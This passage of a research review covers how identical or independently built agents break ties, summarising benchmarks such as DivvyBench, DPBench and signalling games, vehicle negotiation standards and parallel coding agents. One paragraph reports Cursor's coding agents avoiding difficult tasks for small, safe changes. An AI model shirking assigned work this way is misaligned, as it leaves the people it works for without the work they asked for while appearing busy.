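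P = 2^k x (2^k - 1) x ... x (2^k - n + 1) / 2^(nk)

If two players draw the same string, nothing distinguishes them, so they act alike and fail. If all the strings differ, the players can sort them and take the actions in that order. For two players who each draw k random bits, the chance of success is 1 - 1/2^k, which is 50% with one bit each and 99.9% with ten. Extra bits would not help without announcements, because if each player independently chooses the first action with probability q, their choices differ with probability 2q(1 - q), which is at most 50%.

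The method, called Diamond Attention, applies the same idea at every time step. Each agent draws a random number between 0 and 1 and broadcasts it. It then ignores the agents with lower numbers and considers those with higher ones. The agent with the highest number therefore considers only the tasks, while the agent with the lowest considers the tasks and every other agent. All the agents use the same network, but their different ranks lead them to act differently.

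In tests on the XOR game, the agents either always took the action their network rated most probable or drew an action at random according to the network's probabilities. The table gives the success rates.

| Method | 2 players, most probable action | 2 players, random draw | 3 players, most probable action | 3 players, random draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six other training methods | 0% | 50% | 0% | 22% |
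| Diamond Attention without ranks | 0% | 50% | 0% | 22% |
| Diamond Attention with unstructured noise instead of ranks | 0% | 50% | 0% | 22% |
| MAT, in which agents choose in a fixed order | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Diamond Attention | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The fixed order in MAT works as well as random ranks, but someone has to supply the order. The failure with unstructured noise shows that randomness alone is not enough. The agents also have to compare their draws and use the result to take different roles.

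The ranks made little difference in a game where agents collected food that reappeared in random places, because the agents' different views of the food were already enough to separate their roles. In SMACLite, a simulated battle game, the researchers trained agents on one battle and tested them on a larger one. Agents with ranks won 49.7% of the larger battles, while those without ranks won none. In the original battle, however, agents with ranks won only 83.2% of the time, compared with 100% for the other methods.

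Learning to use the ranks can also be difficult. Agents trained as a pair to choose among three actions failed every time when a third player joined, although random choice would have succeeded 22% of the time. With five players, training did not work at all, because random play scores in only 3.8% of such games and the agents rarely received a reward to learn from.

The agents in each team were copies of one network, so they interpreted the numbers the same way, which agents from separate developers might not do. The method also assumes that every agent can broadcast to all the others within one time step. Patil and colleagues note that agents limited to one-to-one messages would need an extra procedure to agree on the numbers, and that this procedure would itself need coordination.

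### Negotiation between vehicles

Connected vehicles can already broadcast their position and speed by radio. Other vehicles can use these data to predict their movements, but the vehicles still haven't agreed on who goes first. Standards bodies have therefore been developing messages about planned manoeuvres. In some designs, a vehicle broadcasts its intended path and other vehicles adjust to it. In other designs, the vehicles negotiate explicitly.

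In the United States, SAE's *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service* (2023) sets out use cases, system requirements and messages for coordinating manoeuvres. Ordinary vehicles send requests and receive responses, while special vehicles such as ambulances use a separate protocol.

Europe is at an earlier stage. ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Vehicular Communications; Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS)* (2024) is a preparatory study for a standard. *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Negotiation Via Manoeuvre Coordination Messages for Cooperative Cut-in Scenarios* (January 2026) still called the European standard "ongoing". It demonstrates the planned messages for cut-ins, in which one vehicle moves into the space in front of another.

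A request gives the cars different roles. Suppose car A asks to move in ahead of car B. If B agrees, it leaves a gap and A moves over. If B refuses or does not reply, A stays in its lane. The tie can return if two cars on either side of an empty lane ask to enter the same space at once, so a complete protocol needs a rule for simultaneous requests.

### Missing channels, delays and false messages

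Agents from different makers may have no common channel. A warehouse robot and another company's delivery robot, for example, may use different radios or message formats. Their makers would have to agree on a format in advance. That format is itself a kind of fixed rule, but it can cover many ties. If the makers agree on how their agents announce plans and compare random numbers, they do not have to foresee every encounter.

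A robot can sometimes signal its choice by moving instead of by radio. If it moves to its right while the other robot is still far away, the other can match it. If both move at once to incompatible sides, the tie remains and they have less distance in which to settle it.

Delay is a greater problem for fast vehicles. Two cars driving towards each other, each at 25 metres per second, get 5 metres closer every tenth of a second. Radio systems also limit transmissions when a channel is crowded, and Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues found that these limits can significantly affect manoeuvre coordination. Messages may therefore be slowest in dense traffic, where vehicles need them most. Vehicles can reduce the problem by starting early and settling clashes with a single exchange of random numbers, but they still need a safe action if no answer arrives.

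An agent may also send false messages. In the corridor it has nothing to gain by lying, because both agents want to match. But at a narrow gap, a maker could program its robots to always announce the highest possible number so that they go first. Ethernet has a similar weakness. Metcalfe and Boggs point out that a computer could take over the cable by not lengthening its wait after collisions. Software in each computer prevented this on their network, but independent makers control their own software.

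Cryptography can partly solve this problem. Each robot first sends a sealed version of its number, which fixes the number without revealing it, and then both reveal their numbers. If the sum is even, the robot with the higher number goes first, and if it is odd, the robot with the lower number does. A robot that always picks the highest number now wins only about half the time against a partner that draws at random. This method requires an extra exchange of messages. A robot that expects to lose can also refuse to reveal its number, so the others need a rule for that case.

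A faulty or malicious agent can still announce "right" and then go left. A digital signature can show who sent a message, but not whether the sender will do what it announced. The receiver can check the announcement against the other vehicle's movement, but it must do so while it still has room to stop.

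## Copies of one model: choosing alike and choosing apart

Many agents that meet will be copies of one another, such as robots from one maker's fleet or coding agents that run on the same language model. Copies that always respond to the same input in the same way can choose the same side in the corridor, but Angluin's result implies that they cannot have one go and the other wait at a narrow gap.

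Language models complicate this because they usually pick at random among likely answers. Suppose each of two copies keeps right with probability q and otherwise keeps left. They pick the same side with probability q² + (1 - q)². In the corridor game, swerving is worthwhile only if that probability exceeds 21/22, so each copy must choose one side at least 97.7% of the time. A model that keeps right nine times out of ten would pass a copy of itself safely only 82% of the time.

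### How often copies can choose apart

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, give a limit on how well copies can split. Suppose N agents each choose one of K targets, without messages and with the same probabilities. They can all choose the same target every time, if they all put their whole probability on it. But the chance that they all choose different targets is at most

(1 - 1/K) x (1 - 2/K) x ... x (1 - (N - 1)/K)

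The second agent has to avoid one target, the third two, and so on. The agents reach this limit by choosing each target with equal probability, since any shared favourite makes collisions more likely.

| Agents | Targets | Best chance that all match | Best chance that all differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 8 | 100% | 87.5% |
| 5 | 5 | 100% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 20 | 100% | 58% |

The limit depends only on the numbers of agents and targets, so a better model or prompt cannot raise it while the agents all have the same probabilities. Adding spare targets does raise it. Patil and colleagues' formula for random ranks is the same, with the number of possible draws in place of the number of targets.

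Agents can also avoid the limit if something gives them different probabilities. Copies of one model may differ in their place in the task, for example if only one robot can see the far side of the gap. *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang and Lawry, 2026) gives a formal test for such differences. Two agents are interchangeable if swapping them, and relabelling everything else to fit, leaves the value of every possible joint policy unchanged.

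But a permanent difference between the agents would not solve both kinds of problem. Yuan and colleagues measure the difference between two agents' probabilities on a scale from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when the agents have no target in common. If there are K targets and the difference is d, the agents choose different targets with probability at most 1 - (1 - d)²/K and the same target with probability at most 1 - d. To be certain of success, they need d = 1 when they have to split and d = 0 when they have to match. A pair that faces both kinds of problem therefore has to recognise which one it is facing and adjust its probabilities to suit.

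### Light balls and heavy balls

DivvyBench, a set of games from the same paper, tests whether language models can do this. Two agents have ten steps to take eight targets, which are coloured balls in the tabletop version. If both agents reach for a light ball, they collide and neither gets it, so exactly one must reach for it. To take a heavy ball, both must reach for it in the same step. The agents see the same list of balls and choose at the same time, without exchanging messages.

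Games with only light balls are splitting problems, games with only heavy balls are matching problems, and mixed games contain four of each. Two other versions replace the balls with areas for drones to survey and places in an apartment for robots to search.

In the main experiments, both agents were copies of the language model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Their prompts were the same except that one agent was the "Leader" and the other the "Follower". The researchers told the agents that they reasoned in exactly the same way, much as Hayler and colleagues told theirs that they faced an identical instance. The researchers compared several sets of instructions for how to reason. A team succeeded only if it took all eight targets.

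| Instruction to each agent | Splitting | Matching | Mixed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the most useful action | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% | 64.7% |
| Take the option that stands out | 47.3% | 42.0% | 50.0% | 46.4% |
| Reject arbitrary choices | 57.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% | 53.3% |
| Predict the partner and respond | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% | 71.1% |
| Divide the work using the scene and the roles | 99.3% | 100% | 99.3% | 99.6% |

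With the plain instruction in the first row, the copies nearly always matched but often failed to split. In an experiment with the tabletop version, the researchers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0, so the model always chose its most probable answer. The agents completed none of the splitting games, with or without the names "Leader" and "Follower". The names distinguished the agents but did not assign balls to them. Both agents reached for the same obvious ball, and after each collision they changed their minds in the same way and collided again.

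A higher temperature led the agents to choose different balls on some steps, but it also made them match less reliably in games with heavy balls. It is a poor substitute for choosing uniformly at random. Calculating from the rules, two agents that picked uniformly among the remaining balls would finish about 98% of the splitting games within ten steps. They could collide six times and still finish, and they would rarely collide that often. The models did far worse because they kept preferring the same balls, and raising the temperature only weakened that preference. Uniform random choice isn't a general solution either, since it would finish fewer than one in a thousand of the matching games.

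### Why predicting a copy fails

An agent that expects its partner to take the red ball can take the blue one instead. But if the partner is a copy, it expects the first agent to take red and also switches to blue, so both predictions are wrong and the agents choose the same ball. If each agent predicts the switch to blue, both move on to the same other ball. Each agent can consult only its own reasoning, which contains nothing to distinguish it from its partner.

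Yuan and colleagues compared the agents' predictions with what their partners then did. The predictions were right about 92% of the time in matching games, where the agents would have coordinated without them. In splitting games they were right 34% of the time on the first step and 31% later, so seeing the partner's earlier choices did not help.

Prediction still raised success in the splitting games from 40.7% to 72.7%. Wrong predictions do no harm in these games if they lead the agents to different balls. Differences between the agents' choices did harm in matching games, where several balls sometimes seemed equally obvious. Each agent then chose one privately, and their choices sometimes differed.

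### Dividing the work by a common order

The successful method, which gives *Theory of Scene* its name, asks each agent to describe the situation before it acts. The agent first decides whether the roles already divide the work. It then decides whether each target needs all the agents, only one agent, or several stages in order. Finally, it follows a rule for that kind of target:

- If a target needs everyone, all the agents take the first such target in a common order.
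- If it needs only one, each agent takes its own share of the order, according to its role.
- If it has stages, each agent works on the stage that belongs to its role.

With four light balls left, for example, the Leader might take the first and the Follower the second, so neither has to predict the other's choice.

The roles became useful once the agents had a rule connecting roles to balls. The next table shows success in the splitting games when the agents followed these instructions but had different labels.

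| Labels | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 12.7% | 11.3% |
| "A0" and "A1" | 92.7% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| "Leader" and "Follower" | 100% | 99.3% | 99.3% |

Even good instructions failed when the agents had no labels, as the theory predicts. Labels gave the agents the single bit of information they needed, although "A0" and "A1" worked slightly less well than the role names at temperature 0.

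The prompt gives the agents rules for dividing the work, so Yuan and colleagues are only partly right to say that the agents derive the division themselves. The method is close to Boutilier's convention, in which agents share a ranking of themselves and of their actions. The agents still have to recognise which rule fits each target and find an order for the targets. Recognising the right rule matters a great deal. When the researchers removed the instructions about what each target requires, success in mixed games fell from 99.3% to 18.0%.

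In another experiment, the researchers reversed the list of targets for one agent to test whether the two agents could find a common order without help. With the plain instruction, success in splitting games rose from 40.7% to 94.7%, while success in matching games fell from 96.7% to zero. Both agents tended to choose the target at the top of their own list, so reversing one list led them to choose different targets in both kinds of game.

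Agents that followed the scene-based instructions did much better with reversed lists. They succeeded in 99.3% of splitting games, 93.3% of matching games and 83.3% of mixed games. They could no longer rely on the order of the list, and in most of their decisions they used alphabetical order instead. Alphabetical order is a focal point that each copy can work out for itself, as long as both use the same names.

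The results held for three other models, with average success between 98% and 100%. All four models were fairly small, and the researchers switched off extended reasoning in the main experiments. Each version of the game used the same eight targets every time, so the 150 games behind each figure in the main comparison covered only three scenes.

Agents that predicted their partners did better when paired with a different model, but only if that model was capable. Their average success rate rose from 71.1% to 83.8% when the second agent ran on Gemma-4-26B, but fell to 66.2% with the weaker Qwen3.5-9B. Scene-based agents succeeded in at least 98% of games with either partner, since both agents had the same instructions.

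Copies can also make the same mistake at the same time. In a resource game called GovSim, five agents privately decide how much to take from a common pool of up to 100 units, and whatever remains doubles. They can take half of a full pool every round without exhausting it. Agents with the scene-based instructions usually divided that half equally. In one version of the game, however, half of the runs had collapsed by round 12. The collapse came in a single round, when the agents divided the whole pool instead of the half they could safely take. If only one agent had made this error, the others would have left enough for the pool to recover.

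### Language models as dining philosophers

In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) gave language models the dining philosophers problem. In the main version, five copies of one model play the philosophers around the table. At each step, every philosopher grabs the left or right fork, releases its forks, or waits. The game counts as deadlocked if each philosopher holds one fork.

The philosophers acted at the same time and could not exchange messages. The researchers also counted a game as deadlocked if the philosophers had not eaten enough meals within 30 steps.

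| Player | Games | Deadlock | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random legal moves | 30 | 13.3% | 5.3% to 29.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25.0% | 11.2% to 46.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55.0% | 34.2% to 74.2% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70.0% | 48.1% to 85.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7% | 59.1% to 88.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90.0% | 74.4% to 96.5% |

No model had a lower deadlock rate than random play, though GPT-5.2's result is statistically compatible with it. Random players have no habits, so five of them rarely all reach to the same side. As in DivvyBench, the models' shared preferences made them worse than random players at making different choices.

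When the philosophers acted one after another, random players and three of the models never deadlocked, because each philosopher could see what the previous ones had done. Claude Opus 4.5 still failed in 60% of games and Grok 4.1 in 25%. In Claude's failed games, about 36% of actions were waits, and the philosophers ran out of time without anyone holding two forks.

The researchers then changed the conditions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that had failed most often.

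| Change for Gemini 2.5 Flash | Deadlock | Meals per step, whole group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 0.146 |
| Memory of the last five steps | 90.0% | 0.272 |
| One round of messages before each action | 86.7% | 0.141 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.557 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5.0% | 0.532 |
| Instruction to predict the neighbours | 5.0% | 0.585 |
| Instruction to vary the timing | 0% | 0.275 |
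| Rule for which fork to take first | 0% | 0.733 |

One round of messages hardly helped. All the philosophers announced their plans at once and then had to act, so they could discover a clash but couldn't check whether their new plans were compatible. With three rounds, they could revise their plans and see each other's revisions. They did what they had announced only 76% of the time, but this was enough to avoid deadlock. The extra messages required four to five times as many calls to the model per game.

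The fork rule used fewer resources and led to the most meals. Philosophers with even numbers took the right fork first, and those with odd numbers took the left. An even-numbered philosopher and an odd-numbered neighbour may then want the same first fork. One gets it and the other waits with empty hands, so the five cannot all hold one fork each. The rule works because every philosopher has a number and knows which fork to take first based on it.

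The instruction to vary the timing was for philosophers to wait a turn or two now and then. This resembles Lehmann and Rabin's coin tosses and needs no numbers. But the group ate far less often than under the fork rule, probably because philosophers spent turns waiting.

The philosophers did better when told to predict their neighbours, even though predicting a copy often failed in DivvyBench. Their prompt also advised them to consider waiting if everyone was likely to grab at once, which may account for much of the improvement.

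Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the rules around the agents, rather than the model's ability, determine whether the agents coordinate. Their evidence supports the claim about rules better than the claim about ability. A paragraph of instructions greatly changed Gemini's results, but GPT-5.2 deadlocked much less often than Gemini under identical rules. The researchers tested most of the changes in the table in only 20 games each, so even zero observed deadlocks is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%. Apart from the single round of messages, they tested these changes on only one model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

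### Coding agents that pick the same task

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a more practical test at Anthropic, in which 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. No agent was in charge, and each usually chose what it considered the "next most obvious" problem. This is risky for copies because they may all choose the same one.

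Locks prevented most duplication at first. An agent claimed a task by adding a file with the task's name to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system accepted the first claim and the second agent had to choose again. This worked while the compiler was failing many separate tests, because there were plenty of different tasks to claim.

The agents got stuck when they tried to compile Linux, which was effectively one large task. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established compiler, to compile a random selection of most of the files on each attempt, leaving only the rest to the agents' compiler. Different agents then ran into different bugs. Like the reversed lists in DivvyBench, this gave the agents different things to look at, so they did not have to agree on who would fix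 what.

Locks can create problems of their own. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes experiments at Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools. Agents of equal status claimed tasks through a shared file, with a lock to stop two agents from taking the same task. Some held the lock too long, failed to release it or changed the file without holding it. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three.

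Cursor then removed the lock and rejected an agent's update if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more reliable, but the agents began to avoid difficult tasks and made small, safe changes instead. The company had more success when it gave the agents different roles. Planners divided the project into tasks, and workers completed them without coordinating with one another. Lin reports that this solved most of the coordination problems and let hundreds of workers share one codebase with few conflicts.

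Even a perfect lock only prevents agents from doing the same task at the same time. Once an agent finishes a task and releases the lock, another may claim the task and do it again. *Before the Pull Request* (2026) tested this with 32 simulated agents that chose from an abstract pool of tasks. With locks alone, 64% of completed tasks repeated work that another agent had already finished. When the agents also checked a shared record of finished tasks, no completed tasks repeated earlier work. The agents were simple programs, not language models, so the result shows how the failure arises but not how often real coding agents repeat work.

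A shared record also helped Claude agents produce the first computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in August 2026. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, reports that early attempts failed because agents lost track of the project and duplicated work. The group's platform, Prove2Me, then kept all the statements in one shared graph that showed which theorems depended on which. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes each statement as a "card" that holds its proof once the platform has accepted one. The agents finished in eleven days with a proof that uses 29,511 theorems. DAPLab was describing its own product, and the new platform may have helped in other ways, but the group's account of the earlier failures fits the reports from Carlini and Lin.

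Controlled tests also support dividing the work before it starts. In *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026), a planner gave concurrent agents separate parts of the code and merged each change before any others that depended on it. The changes combined cleanly in all nine test cases, up from one. But people had to specify the parts by hand, which is harder in a project whose structure is still changing.

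In *Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026), one language model declared what each task would change before another model wrote any code. The system used these declarations to decide which tasks could run at the same time. The share of task pairs that passed rose from 23.3% to 50.0%, though the confidence interval for the improvement was wide, from 9.6 to 60 percentage points. The system scheduled tasks so cautiously that the agents mostly worked one after another, which avoided collisions but lost most of the time that parallel work was meant to save.

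Some duplication is useful. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) analysed 2,124 runs of three leading coding agents, with and without parallel work. Parallel work used more computing, and its effect on success varied between tools and tasks. In some of the runs where it helped, several agents attempted the same problem and a main agent chose the best attempt. Coding agents can discard the attempts they don't need, but two robots that collide in a narrow gap can't undo the collision.

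## Whether independently built language models find the same choice

Copies of one model differ only in their inputs and the random sampling of their answers. Models from different companies have less in common, but they are trained on the same languages and much of the same public text. They may therefore have learned the same focal points, much as people trying to meet in New York without having agreed on a place tend to choose Grand Central Station. More capable models may also be better at predicting what an unfamiliar model will choose, or at detecting when they can't.

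### Focal-point questions for people and models

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each city had 14 questions, and each question came in three versions. Players chose an answer in "pick", predicted a random partner's choice in "guess", and tried to choose the same answer as their partner in "coordinate". Each model answered every question 90 times, with the options in three random orders.

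The score is the chance that two randomly chosen players give the same answer, multiplied by the number of options. Players who choose at random score about 1. Suppose ten players face five options, and six choose one option while four choose another. Two randomly chosen players would then match 47% of the time, for a score of 2.3.

The main comparison covered seven models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families. They scored higher than people in the "pick" version, but this is weak evidence of skill at coordination, because people with no reason to match often choose a personal favourite, while the models tended to give the same answer anyway. The models' lead shrank when players had to guess or coordinate. They did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones.

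In Nottingham, the models favoured options that were central in some way, while people also used other cues, including cultural ones. The models' scores rose to the human level or above when a prompt asked for the option most culturally relevant to people. Asking for the option that stood out most had little effect, as did listing general features that make options stand out.

Models from the same family agreed more often than models from different families. This is a reason to doubt that common training data will be enough to make independently built models choose alike, since the seven models in the main comparison came from only three developers. On a question with two options, swerving in the corridor would be worthwhile only if players scored above 1.9 out of a possible 2.

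Letting GPT-oss-120B reason for longer didn't help when Aharon and colleagues tried it. Its arguments grew more elaborate, but it often ended up choosing the first option in a randomly ordered list. Two agents that do this would choose differently if their lists began with different options, as the copies in DivvyBench did with reversed lists.

Model size did help in a bargaining game, where two players divide discs on a board. If they agree on who gets a disc, that player receives its value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of it. The researchers matched the models' choices with those people had made in an earlier experiment. GPT-oss-120B caused fewer disputes than GPT-oss-20B. Both models earned about 28.5 on average, but their human partners earned 32.0 with the larger model and 18.8 with the smaller one.

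In a last test, models predicted where rescuers had found 65 missing hikers. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro first judged which hikers had ended up near a feature that stands out, such as a trail junction or a shoreline. GPT-5.5 counted 36 and Gemini 19, although both saw the same maps with the true location marked. A prompt that told models to look for such features reduced the average error by 170 metres in GPT-5.5's 36 cases, from 2,580 to 2,410, but by only 11 metres across all 65. A search team could not use the prompt for only those 36 cases, because the models needed the hiker's true location to identify them.

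### A cat, a dog and a light

These questions punish a mismatch lightly and offer no safe alternative. Hayler and colleagues tested models in games that have both a costly mismatch and a way to avoid it, including the cat-and-dog game from the work on off-belief learning. Alice sees an animal behind a wall and Bob has to name it. Their version has these payoffs:

| What the players do | Payoff to the pair |
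|---|---|
| Alice ends the game at once | 1 |
| Alice removes the wall (-5) and Bob names the animal (+10) | 5 |
| Alice signals with the light and Bob guesses right | 10 |
| Alice signals with the light and Bob guesses wrong | -10 |
| Alice signals with the light and Bob declines to guess | 0.5 |

"Light on" could mean cat or dog equally well. If Bob always guesses and reads the signal correctly with probability p, signalling yields 10p - 10(1 - p) on average. This exceeds the safe 5 only when p is above 75%. In the corridor, the threshold is about 95%, so a model that signals recklessly here would be even more dangerous there.

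In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini wrote that neither code was inherently better. It then decided that an action usually stands for the first option, so "on" meant cat, and it signalled to avoid the 5-point penalty for removing the wall. GPT-5.2 reasoned that a light is an active warning, so the "natural" meaning was dog, and it didn't consider declining to guess.

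Gemini 3 Pro used the same code every time, so it did well with copies of itself. Other models had no stable code. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on no matter which animal they saw, so Bob learned nothing from it. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe plan. They removed the wall as Alice and declined to guess as Bob when they saw only a light.

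GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time. When told that its partner was an identical instance of the same model, it did so about 5% of the time. A model that consistently saw one code as natural could have used this information to earn 10. But GPT-5.2 turned the light on for both animals. It seems to have treated "on" as the natural sign for whichever animal it saw, so a copy playing Bob could not have decoded the signal.

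Newer models did not reliably do better. The next table shows how often they removed the wall when allowed different amounts of reasoning.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |

Reasoning helped all three, especially Claude Opus 5. But GPT-5.6 Sol chose the safe option far less often than GPT-5.2, even though it is the more capable model. In the smaller GPT-5 mini, more reasoning lowered the average score from 3.23 at low effort to 0.86 at high effort, because its reasoning more often led it to assume that its partner shared its code.

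### Programs that agree only with their relatives

Hayler and colleagues also gave models a single attempt to write a program that would play the game for them. They warned the models that the program would meet programs from other models, and that incompatible conventions were a common cause of failure. The table shows average scores in the cat-and-dog game.

| Model | Program with itself | Separate programs by the same model | Programs by other models |
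|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | -3.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | -1.63 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | -3.33 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | -7.50 | 1.20 |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each wrote the same code repeatedly, so a company that tested either model only against itself would have seen almost perfect coordination. With programs from other models, both did worse than coin tosses would have. Claude Opus 4.5 often wrote programs that were incompatible with its own earlier ones. The middle column is based on only three pairings per model, but the general pattern is clear. None of the five models averaged close to the safe 5 with other models' programs.

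Many of these programs relied on the order of words, but they didn't all put "on" and "off" in the same order. Cat comes before dog, so some programs paired "cat" with "on", the first word in "on/off". Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, which put "off" first and made it mean cat.

The order can also change with the language. *Cat* comes before *dog* in English, but *Katze* (cat) comes after *Hund* (dog) in German. If one agent reads a description in English and another reads it in German, and both assign the animals to signals 0 and 1 in alphabetical order, they will use opposite codes. Translating the game into German also changed how some models played, even though the payoffs were the same. Qwen3-14B, for instance, more often ended the game at once instead of removing the wall.

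Alphabetical order works well as a shared rule when no other rule competes with it. In Tiny Hanabi, a simplified card game, the first player holds card 1 or 2 and plays A, B or C, and the second player sees this move and responds. Both can play B and be sure of scoring 8. They can also use A and C as a code for the cards and score 10, but a misreading can leave them with nothing. Hayler and colleagues made a version in which A for 1 and C for 2 works as well as the reverse. Programs from different models nearly all chose A for 1, and they averaged 9.53. Programs trained with methods that ignore the meaning of labels would score 8.

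In the original version, only the reverse code (A for 2, C for 1) always earns 10. Some programs chose based on the payoffs, while others used alphabetical order. The programs averaged 6.48, less than they would have earned by always playing B. A shared language can therefore help agents break a tie, but it can also give them a second option to consider when one was already best.

The same conflict appeared in a game where one lever gave a slightly higher reward than the others (1.01 instead of 1) and another had a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs. Only Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the option with the higher reward in this game and a similar one.

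Models did better when they could use meaning more directly. In a hint game, one player shows a card from its own hand to indicate a target card in its partner's hand. When models chose each move themselves, they reasoned much as people do. They showed a card identical to the target if they had one, or a similar card if not. If none of their cards resembled the target, they showed one that didn't resemble any of the alternatives either. Models from four companies won every game in three of the four types of situation, and 92% of games in the hardest.

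Even here, a model could fail by using an unnecessarily complicated rule. Claude Sonnet 4.6 once showed its 1C card as a hint to choose 1C. Grok 4.1 Fast held a 1C, but it sorted both hands, found that the hint was second in Claude's, and chose the second card in its own, which was 2A.

### The narrow tunnel and the brittle bridge

Hayler and colleagues based one of their games on a video of two Waymo cars at a narrow passage, each trying to let the other go first. Two agents start at opposite ends of a row of five tiles and have to swap places. The middle tile holds only one agent. Both agents act at the same time on each turn, and each can move left, move right or stay. The pair loses a point for every turn before they finish. If both try to enter the middle tile at once, neither moves.

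This is a splitting problem, but the agents are travelling in different directions, and a rule can use that difference. Two such rules were common among the models. Claude Opus 4.5, in a published example, had the agent heading left go first, while GPT-5.2 had the agent heading right go first. Either rule gets both agents through quickly if both follow it.

If the models make different choices, the result depends on which end each program starts from. Suppose the GPT-5.2 program heads right and the Claude program heads left. Each gives itself priority, so both try to enter and block each other. If they swap ends, each gives the other priority, and both wait. In both cases they can remain stuck unless one of them can detect the problem and change its plan.

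Programs from different models failed in 17% of tunnel games, where failure means losing 20 points or more. Claude's separate programs failed in 67% of games with one another, a figure that again rests on three pairings. Two copies of a model rarely failed when they chose each move themselves, perhaps because they could react to what had happened instead of following a fixed program. Grok 4.1 Fast never failed this way, and GPT-5.2 failed in 2% of games.

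A second game penalizes mistakes much more heavily. Two agents start on the same side of a bridge five tiles long, which collapses if both are on it for more than one turn in a row. The penalty for a collapse is 1,000 points. Agents that step onto the bridge at the same moment can still avoid a collapse if one steps back immediately. Copies of Grok 4.1 Fast failed in 14% of games and lost about 150 points on average, so most or all of these failures must have been collapses. Copies of GPT-5.2 failed in 10% of games but lost only 13 points on average. A single collapse in their 50 games would have added 20 points to that average loss, so they were slow but never broke the bridge.

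### A shared warning against private codes

As a remedy, Hayler and colleagues propose a "coordination-friendly definition", a short text that every developer would add to its agents' instructions. In their handwritten version, an agent must reject any plan that relies on an arbitrary convention. The agent checks whether another signalling code would work just as well and whether the two players could swap roles. If either is true, it has to find another plan.

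Developers would then share a general idea but no code, as Treutlein and colleagues proposed. The definition is also a fixed rule, but it covers how to choose rather than which side to take. The next table shows the definition's effect on pairs of copies that chose each move themselves. The repeated signalling game resembles the cat-and-dog game but has ten rounds. In the repeated game, always revealing the answer earns a safe 50, while a shared code can earn up to 100.

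| Game | Model | Score without definition | Failures | Score with definition | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | Grok 4.1 Fast | -0.75 | 53% | 5.00 | 0% |
| Cat and dog | GPT-5.2 | 4.50 | 9% | 5.00 | 0% |
| Repeated signalling | Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.80 | 4% | 50.00 | 0% |
| Repeated signalling | GPT-5.2 | 82.71 | 16% | 50.00 | 0% |
| Narrow tunnel | Grok 4.1 Fast | -5.58 | 0% | -5.94 | 0% |
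| Narrow tunnel | GPT-5.2 | -8.92 | 2% | -8.38 | 2% |
| Brittle bridge | Grok 4.1 Fast | -149.69 | 14% | -15.86 | 30% |
| Brittle bridge | GPT-5.2 | -13.00 | 10% | -13.72 | 10% |

In the cat-and-dog game, the definition solved the problem completely, and it also worked between different models. The researchers paired Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 in every combination, with five games for each. With the definition, every game ended with the safe 5. When the researchers tried examples of good coordination from other games instead, many pairs were still unreliable.

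In repeated play, agents without the definition could agree on a code in the first rounds and use it for the rest of the game. Agents given the definition revealed the answer in every round, because any code they might have formed was arbitrary. This eliminated a few failures but lowered their score by between 40% and 48%.

In the bridge game, Grok's agents failed twice as often with the definition but lost far fewer points. Neither agent would take the arbitrary role of going first, so in some games both waited. Their average score of about -16 rules out even one collapse in 50 games. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether a deadlock is acceptable. Hayler and colleagues prefer too much caution to the confident use of private codes, but they regard the loss of useful conventions as an unsolved problem.

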